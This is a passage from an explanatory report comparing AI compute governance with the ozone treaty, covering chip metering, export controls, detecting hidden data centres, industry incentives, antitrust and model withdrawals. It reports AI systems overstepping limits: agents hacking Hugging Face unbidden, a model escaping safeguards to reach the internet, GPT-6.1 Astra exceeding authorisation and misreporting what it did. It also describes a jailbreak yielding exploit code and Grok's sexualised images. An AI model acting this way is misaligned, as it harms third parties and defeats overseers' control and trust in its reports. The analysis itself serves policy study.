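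A production quota does not control what buyers do with their chips, so several proposals would also limit how many calculations the chips can do. Under one method, offline licensing, each chip counts its operations and slows down or stops when it has used up a set budget. Its owner then needs a new digital licence, which the authorities can refuse. Intel already sells some server processors with features that customers unlock later. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that companies could add licensing to existing AI chips through a software update within a year, but a well-funded user could probably tamper with it.

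Developers could also split one large run into many small ones, each below the cap. To prevent this, James Petrie and other hardware researchers have proposed that each chip attach to its results a tamper-proof record of the amount of calculation that produced them. The next chip would add its own work to the total, and an inspector could read the full amount from the finished model.

No chip can yet check compliance with limits on AI. Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 hardware methods in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. H100 chips already contain counters that record their operations, but engineers designed these for finding faults, and users can access them through the chip's software. Petrie has suggested spreading about 10,000 tiny security circuits across each chip, which would take up less than 1 per cent of an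 H100's transistors. Another design would seal the chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out, but nobody has worked out how much this would slow the chip.

Ansari cites a 2024 estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such metering, and that enough of the new chips would take another 4 years to reach users, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Scher and colleagues use the same estimate's figures for stronger security, which put development at two to five years. They hope that engineers could then refit existing chips in one or two years if officials already knew where the chips were, and their plan depends on inspectors until then.

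### What developers have to report

Governments have set reporting rules for AI developers and their cloud suppliers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. An American order from October 2023 required developers to report training runs above a threshold and cloud companies to report very large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers.

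The United States may return to regulation. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reports that in November 2026 two members of the House of Representatives were working on a draft of the FRONTIER Act, which would set minimum federal safeguards for powerful models.

Ansari points out that the European, American and British approaches have all relied on developers' own compute figures. None of them has an independent check like the EPA's comparison of CFC output with raw materials.

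Cloud companies' billing records could serve the same purpose, since they already list how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Suppose a developer reports a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but its cloud supplier billed it for 10,000 H100s for 60 days. At half speed those chips could have performed about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times the reported figure, so the developer would have to explain what else it used them for. This would work best for companies that rent most of their chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta own theirs, so no separate supplier could confirm their figures. A customer could also divide its work among several cloud companies, and nobody currently adds up the totals.

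### Export controls and smuggling

The MIRI draft uses trade to encourage countries to join, as the Montreal Protocol did. Members could normally sell chips to one another, after giving 14 days' notice and obtaining approval, but would normally refuse to sell to anyone else.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 to hold China back rather than bring it into an agreement, although any AI treaty would need China as a member. The controls also give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own chips, which would weaken the supply-chain leverage a later treaty would depend on.

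Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers case by case, though Nvidia says it has stopped these sales. By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach three stricter bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would block for at least 18 months sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. Another, the Match Act, would tighten limits on chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML.

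Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries without importing them. The Montreal Protocol had a similar loophole for the CFCs inside imported refrigerators. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 partly closes the loophole for chips. Kasanmascheff reports that it requires a licence for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. An operator may also need a licence to start supplying such a company from chips it already has.

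Smugglers have evaded the controls on a large scale. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that they brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is only about 2 per cent of the world's stock, but if the chips were about as powerful as H100s, they would equal nearly half of Chinese companies' recorded holdings at the end of 2025 and be enough for 28 clusters the size of the one Meta used to train Llama 3. As with CFCs, outsiders can only estimate how much was smuggled. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a major Nvidia customer in Singapore is accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

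The remaining bill, the Chip Security Act, is a response to this smuggling. It would make the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips sold abroad or check that buyers still have them. One method is to time how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but the missing reply would be a warning. This method cannot show what the chip is calculating.

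In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. About two weeks later it announced that some foreign cloud customers would have to install its software for locating chips. CFC makers also changed their view of what was feasible as regulation approached, so governments should probably not let chip companies alone decide which checks are possible.

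The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the method, and one option is "periodic" inspection. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post on the version that a House committee passed in March, Rehman (2026) objects that owners could move illegal chips before a predictable visit. Rehman has no legal training, but a Chinese foam maker reportedly received phone calls warning it of inspections, which supports the objection.

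### A fixed cap weakens every year

A kilogram of CFC-12 destroyed as much ozone in 1996 as it had in 1986, so the treaty's members could set a limit in kilograms and leave it alone. A FLOP becomes more useful over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less calculation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed has been falling by a factor of three each year. If it falls by a factor *g* each year, the time before a fixed cap allows models that once needed ten times as much compute is

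*years = log 10 ÷ log g*

which gives 2.1 years when *g* is 3. If progress were twice as fast, with *g* at 6, it would take only 1.3 years.

Efficiency gains would severely weaken the MIRI draft, which bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those above 10²². With efficiency improving threefold each year, a run of 10²² FLOP would in 4.2 years produce a model as capable as a 10²⁴ FLOP run does today. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train such a model in about a week without telling anybody. With sixfold yearly improvement, this would be possible in 2.6 years.

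Tamper-proof chips could take 5.5 to 8 years to deploy, which makes the problem worse. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a developer would by then need 420 to 6,600 times less compute to train a given model. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, cut the necessary calculation by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

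A fixed cap would still slow developers down. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, roughly quadrupling each year. Combined with threefold annual gains in efficiency, this gives developers the equivalent of 12 times as much compute each year, or 144 times as much over two years. Under a fixed cap they would get only the efficiency gains, a factor of nine over two years. They might get less, because finding better algorithms also takes experiments on chips.

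Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well. Their treaty would ban work on more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, and inspectors would interview researchers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the necessary skills. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The Montreal Protocol never had to restrict research, and governments wanted chemists to find new ways of replacing CFCs.

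Al Ramiah and colleagues propose instead that regulators give new models a broad set of tests and, when a model reaches an old score with less compute, lower the cap to match. The EU already allows the European Commission to change its threshold without a new law, though Ansari reports that some experts want to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP because so many models are crossing the present one. Raising the threshold keeps regulators' attention on the largest developers, but a treaty meant to prevent a particular capability has to lower its limit as that capability takes less compute to reach.

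### Searching for hidden data centres

Air samples revealed the illegal CFC-11, but training an AI model releases nothing comparable. Outsiders therefore have to look for the building where the training happens and for signs of what the chips inside are doing.

Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten think this works reliably above about 10 megawatts, the power needed by roughly 10,000 H100s. A data centre that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on small buildings. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a supermarket's or a hospital's, and a data centre with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. In one test, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images and missed all four of the smaller ones. This was a single study with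 few small sites, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit. The table shows how long different clusters would need to reach three proposed limits, using the same calculation as before. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would ban only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Hidden cluster | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
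| 100 H100s | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

Large clusters lose some time passing data between chips, so the real figures would be higher. But a cluster of 1,000 H100s, which satellites would probably miss, could still break the MIRI ban within a few weeks. Breaking a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year would take more than 30,000 H100s, and a site that large would be much harder to hide. Higher limits are therefore easier to check. But if efficiency keeps improving threefold each year, governments would have to lower a limit of 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ within about six years to keep it equally strict.

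These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be hard to conceal. Whistleblowers, building permits and sales records might expose some of them. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to find the existing hidden chips only once, at the start of the treaty.

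Electricity records can help detect AI training when the local power company cooperates. Unlike most commercial buildings, a data centre running at full load draws steady power day and night. Cryptocurrency mines do too, and American officials have identified 137 of them. Small training runs are hard to detect this way. Training BLOOM, an open language model, drew about 150 kilowatts on average, an ordinary load for a mid-sized business. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms about AI training.

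Inspectors can learn much more inside a declared site. They could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared calculations to see whether the results match. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the MIRI draft would require the operator to switch them off. Governments have some experience with this kind of supervision, since the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with more than 1,400 cameras.

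Ansari reports that software classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work, and they would raise many false alarms even if operators were honest. In a data centre running 1,000 jobs, 20 of them training runs, software that got 5 per cent of each kind wrong would correctly flag 19 training runs but also flag 49 other jobs.

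Inspectors would then have to look more closely at those 68 jobs, some of which might involve trade secrets or military work. CFC makers mostly had to reveal only their output. The jointly trusted data centre that Harack and colleagues propose is meant to confirm that a job followed the rules without revealing the job itself, but nobody has built one yet.

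## Do AI companies have reasons like DuPont's to accept binding limits?

Even if inspectors could check a limit, companies and governments would still have to be willing to accept it. In September 2024, Tom Dlal called the Montreal Protocol one of the greatest examples of international cooperation in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Another user replied that it was a misleading precedent for AI because ozone had been "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", since a few companies made CFCs in very few plants and could easily switch to something else. A further reply was that AI is concentrated too. Only a handful of labs had frontier models, all in one country, so pausing them for a while "wouldn't actually be that hard".

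When there are only a few AI labs, a government can easily identify whom to negotiate with, but the labs may still refuse limits. Methyl bromide had about as few makers as CFCs, and they fought its phase-out because they had no replacement fumigant to sell. The switch from CFCs was also harder than sceptics assume, since companies did most of the work on substitutes after governments threatened to limit CFCs.

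Admirers of the treaty simplify its history too. Twenty-four countries signed it in Montreal in 1987, not the 198 given in the summary of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025). Many of the others joined after the members had agreed on trade penalties for outsiders and money for poorer countries.

Josephine Schwab wants an AI treaty to copy the trade penalties. When a reader of her post *What AI governance can learn from climate* asked for practical lessons, she suggested making it expensive to stay out, through legal liability or conditions on market access. She thinks the Paris climate agreement failed partly because countries could leave without penalty.

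### Revenue, substitutes and users

CFCs brought in about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, on thin margins, when the company promised to give them up. For Anthropic and OpenAI, AI models are the main business. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion and had just made a profit for two quarters in a row. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its dependence on one product makes Anthropic look more like Octel, the tetraethyllead maker, than like DuPont, although Octel's market was shrinking.

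Google and Meta have large advertising businesses and could probably afford a slowdown more easily than Anthropic, yet the most prominent proposal for one came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. One reason may be that he was asking for less than DuPont gave up. DuPont had to stop selling CFCs, whereas AI companies could keep selling their existing models. Amodei (2026) also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down would not mean halting training or technical progress.

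DuPont also had more expensive refrigerants to sell as substitutes, and a ban would push customers towards them. AI companies have no obvious equivalent. Amodei wants them to compete on safety, so a company that had already invested in it might gain from strict rules. But if an AI company slowed down, its customers could keep using its current model instead of buying something new.

A slowdown could still be profitable if every developer joined, because each model would stay competitive for longer. For example, a model that cost $3 billion to develop and earned $500 million a month would break even if a better one replaced it after six months, but would make $1.5 billion if it lasted nine. This is probably the closest thing AI developers have to DuPont's CFC substitutes, but the gain disappears if one strong rival keeps going, and it comes at customers' expense.

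In September 2026, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down, which they say could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). Most people who owned a refrigerator never knew what a kilogram of CFC-12 cost, and the replacement kept their food just as cold. In a slowdown, AI users would give up improvements they are paying for. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a delay might lead to deaths as well as prevent them.

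### Slowing down alone and slowing down together

Suppose two equal developers, A and B, would each earn $100 billion if both raced and $90 billion if both slowed down. If only one slowed down, it would earn $60 billion and its rival $120 billion. Suppose also that each developer that races adds a risk of accidents, with an expected cost of $15 billion to each company. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

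| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A 90, B 90 | A 45, B 105 |
| A races | A 105, B 45 | A 70, B 70 |

Companies A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and end up with $70 billion each, although they would have $90 billion each if both slowed down. A law requiring both to slow down would leave each $20 billion better off, so each has a selfish reason to ask for one while refusing to slow down first.

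Schwab's exit costs would work here as a penalty for racing. The penalty would have to exceed $15 billion to keep A from racing if A expects B to slow down, and $25 billion if A expects B to race.

The example depends heavily on how much of the harm the companies expect to bear. Most of the damage from an AI disaster would fall on outsiders, as it did with CFCs. If the expected cost to each company were $2 billion instead of $15 billion, two racing developers would earn $96 billion each, so they would prefer the race to a joint slowdown and would oppose a law. With the profits assumed in the example, the companies want a limit only if each expects a cost above $5 billion. Making them liable for damage would raise that expected cost, which is a reason for Schwab's other suggestion.

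DuPont faced a similar problem with ICI and Atochem, and a treaty solved it because their governments eventually signed. AI companies have a harder time with governments. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That suspicion had some basis, because the plan included strict limits on chip exports, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*.

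In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study from the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) see little prospect of a binding agreement for now. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it gains little by accepting international limits. They argue that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. They expect governments to act only after a crisis, as governments did on nuclear safety after the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

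The ozone hole was a crisis of that kind, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years after the hole was discovered. AI's nearest equivalent so far came in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. Amodei gave two reasons for his proposal, this attack and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. But the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, and it seems to have alarmed the companies more than their governments.

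Governments can change their minds without a disaster. China refused binding climate targets for years, yet it now makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable power than all other countries combined, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*. This is only somewhat encouraging for an AI treaty, because Chinese companies had a substitute for fossil fuels to sell.

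### What the companies did in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer stop without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Four months later, the company said it would expect to slow down or pause if its leading rivals verifiably did the same. It explained that stopping alone would merely "change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). Felstead, a legal researcher, points out that a 2023 open letter asked every lab to pause for six months and none did.

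In July, 1,386 employees of the AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down, but did not ask their employers to stop.

In September Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever its rivals did, but that step slows it down less than the other two would.

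The four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk's support was more limited. He said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that did this could still use the unreleased model to develop the next one, which was one of Amodei's worries.

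The companies also made some sacrifices voluntarily. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt it competitively and called for common standards so that careful companies would not lose out.

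On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of development, and no incident had prompted the delay. The company was also moving dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees would follow. After training a model that advanced the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable models.

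Six weeks is about a third of the best closed models' lead over the best open-weight ones in May, so the delay could hurt Anthropic. But it is much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped to gain. METR, an institute that tests AI systems, estimates that the length of software tasks they can complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months, which means growth of about 27 per cent in six weeks and 8 per cent in 14 days. Anthropic's smaller research projects also continued, which Amodei admitted would make up for some of the lost time.

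The timing gives some reason for suspicion, because Anthropic had raised its $81.3 billion eleven days earlier and could easily afford to wait. But it now had public shareholders, who might have preferred it not to. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its security was not good enough by January. Whether it does so will be a better test of its willingness to act against its commercial interests.

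OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of 29 September, which is voluntary, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. On 3 December the companies agreed to appoint an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A committee of each company's board would aim to review compliance by the same date. Auditors could find that a company had broken its own rules, but these commitments do not limit how fast it develops new models.

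The companies have been more willing to support laws that would bind everyone. In June Amodei said the government should have the power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay set out principles for a federal law, including compulsory testing and a regulator that could ban a release. He wrote that only legislation could ensure that most companies complied.

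DuPont also wanted its European rivals bound by the same rules, so a company can make its restraint depend on its rivals' and still be sincere. But DuPont promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs altogether, before any law required it. No frontier developer has made a comparable promise, and Anthropic withdrew the nearest thing to one. The developers seem willing to accept rules that also bind their rivals and, without such rules, a delay of a few weeks.

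### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Leading companies may want rules because smaller ones would struggle to comply. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption from competition law at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules.

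The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the same charge and also questions the evaluators' independence. The magazine reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator might hesitate to report bad news about a company that pays it that much, whereas the EPA's inspectors did not depend on DuPont for their income.

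The complaint about costs has some merit. Suppose that audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year. That would be 0.04 per cent of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026, but 20 per cent of the budget of a start-up with $100 million.

Amodei replies that the rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier, a point he has made repeatedly, according to Lawfare. This would exempt most start-ups. It helps less with a developer a few months behind the leaders, which would either bear the burden of the rules or remain free to catch up while the leaders waited.

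Whether a rule helps the leaders also depends on what it limits. Licences and audits burden newcomers most, while a cap on the most capable models affects the leaders first and gives everyone else time to catch up. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave the world less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. That worry is reasonable, but it also suits the interests of a company that is ahead.

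The CFC phase-out made DuPont stronger and its small American competitors weaker, and it still protected the ozone layer. So a company's proposal can be good even if its motive is selfish, though that motive is a reason for somebody else to write the rules. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but thinks the industry should not be left to police itself.

### Competition law

An agreement between rival AI companies to slow down could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they automatically condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, and a joint pause looks very much like one of those.

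Felstead illustrates the risk with a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which each company would test its models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and tell the other companies, which would pause similar models until someone had fixed the problem. The legal risk would be low if each company decided for itself whether to pause, and highest if the companies made a formal agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. The features that would make a pause work, such as commitments, notifications, checks and penalties, are also the evidence a plaintiff would need.

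A safety argument might not help even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. The FTC likewise objected in 1998 to a deal that limited Ethyl's supply of tetraethyllead, even though selling less of it would have benefited public health.

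Less ambitious cooperation carries less antitrust risk. The CFC makers jointly tested the toxicity of their substitutes while still competing to sell them. In 2014 the American competition authorities said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. AI companies could probably share information about dangerous model behaviour on the same basis. But that statement does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

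Amodei asked only for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig 2026). Several current and former officials think legitimate safety work needs no exemption. Most of the competition experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted the authorities to publish guidance. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

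Federal guidance describes what the authorities intend to do, but it does not stop customers or states from suing. The four customers who sued in September are asking for triple damages. They rely on the executives' public statements and have no leaked emails or secret minutes, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They cite Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption as evidence that it knew the risk. The customers do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They still have to persuade a court that public support for a slower pace amounts to an agreement.

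Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified danger thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Congress took that approach with CFCs. DuPont and Allied-Signal never had to agree on how much to make, because the EPA gave each a quota.

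## Which AI harms would shrink if a few companies stopped?

If Congress ordered a handful of AI companies to withdraw a model or stop making new ones, the amount of harm prevented would depend on where the harm came from. Spray cans stopped releasing CFCs soon after production ended, while refrigerators went on leaking for decades. Similarly, a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers disappears when the developer switches it off, but a downloaded model keeps working on users' own computers. Users may also switch to another supplier, which would move the harm rather than reduce it.

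### Models that run on the developer's computers

Most people use ChatGPT, Claude and similar services over the internet. The model runs on the company's servers and users never hold a copy, so the developer can change or remove it for everyone at once.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to reports cited in VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Late on 29 April, OpenAI announced that it had gone back to an earlier version. Users didn't have to do anything for the change to take effect.

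The update passed OpenAI's pre-release checks because none of them tested for flattery. The other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The rollback probably returned flattery to its earlier level rather than eliminating it, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the older version only as having "more balanced behavior". The rollback also came too late for anyone who had already acted on the model's advice.

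A government can also force a withdrawal. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later the US government placed both under export controls, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one.

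The order covered foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The suspension lasted 19 days, according to McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless coding requests.

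The suspension probably prevented little harm. In Anthropic's tests, older and weaker models such as its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. The order did not cover those models, so an attacker could have used one of them instead. However, Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the flaw, and the government may have been right to act before anyone knew how far the bypass went. If the bypass had unlocked hacking skills that only Mythos 5 had, the suspension would have mattered much more, at least for the few months that open-weight models usually need to catch up.

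In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The developers had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits.

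Shelving a model before release leaves no customers to protect and nothing to clean up, but when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, stayed on sale. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to attack other organisations' software suppliers without permission, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Holding back a release also doesn't prevent accidents inside the company. OpenAI had never intended to release the model that did most of the damage in its worst incident so far.

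### Grok's sexualised images

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok on its own computers, so it could have stopped Grok's misuse as quickly as OpenAI withdrew its update. At the end of December 2025, users of Musk's social network X discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress or sexualise them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that large numbers of these images began appearing on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini.

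The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, examined 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, that is about 3 million sexualised images, or roughly three a second, including about 23,000 that probably showed children. Because the last figure rests on only 101 images, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000, even if the sample was random and CCDH classified every image correctly.

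X restricted the feature on 8 January. By the next day, users on X were getting messages from Grok that making or editing images required a paid subscription (Bloomberg Government, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026). On 14 January, when authorities in several countries were already looking into the matter, X announced that it would stop Grok from undressing real people in images (Kapoor, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, 2026).

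The best before-and-after comparison comes from AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). About half of the 20,000 Grok images the group collected from X between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. On 13 and 14 January the share was below 10 per cent. The second measurement came before or on the day X announced its ban, so the ban cannot explain much of the fall. A paywall would reduce the number of images, but it would reduce the sexualised share only if paying users asked for such pictures less often, as a proportion of their requests. AI Forensics took the fall as a sign that X had also installed some safeguards.

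On 9 January people could still make pictures in Grok's separate app without subscribing. AI Forensics, working with Wired, found that the app and website would produce far more explicit images than Grok did on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January the group was still finding pictures of people it suspected were minors. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that, in a mid-January analysis, a think tank found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of the Grok content it examined.

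People who wanted such images could therefore go from X to the app, and many people were making them there. But nobody can say how many users moved without a count of the app's output before the restrictions, since the app may have been just as bad in December. Either way, xAI ran both services and could have restricted both on the same day.

The restrictions did not remove the pictures Grok had already made. On 15 January, X still displayed 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. If the same proportion held for all 23,000, nearly 7,000 were still on X. After X removed a post, anyone with the direct link could still open the picture.

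### Models that anyone can download

If xAI had closed every version of Grok, its users could have made similar pictures at home with downloaded models. Stability AI first released its image generator Stable Diffusion for download in 2022, and Black Forest Labs released a better one, Flux, in August 2024. A company that hosts an image generator can block prompts and filter the results, but someone running a downloaded copy can leave the filters out without the developer knowing.

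In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 variants of such models that uploaders had labelled "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image generators. Almost all were built to make realistic pictures of a particular person. Users downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Of about 2,000 deepfake variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux that the researchers examined more closely, 96 per cent depicted women. Some of the people labelled as celebrities were hardly famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

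The researchers did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they inferred each variant's purpose from its name, labels and description. Download counts are also a poor measure of how many images people made, because one copy might produce none or thousands. The study could not include variants shared in private groups.

Making a variant is easy because the user doesn't have to retrain the whole model. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them:

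*new parameters = original parameters + A × B*

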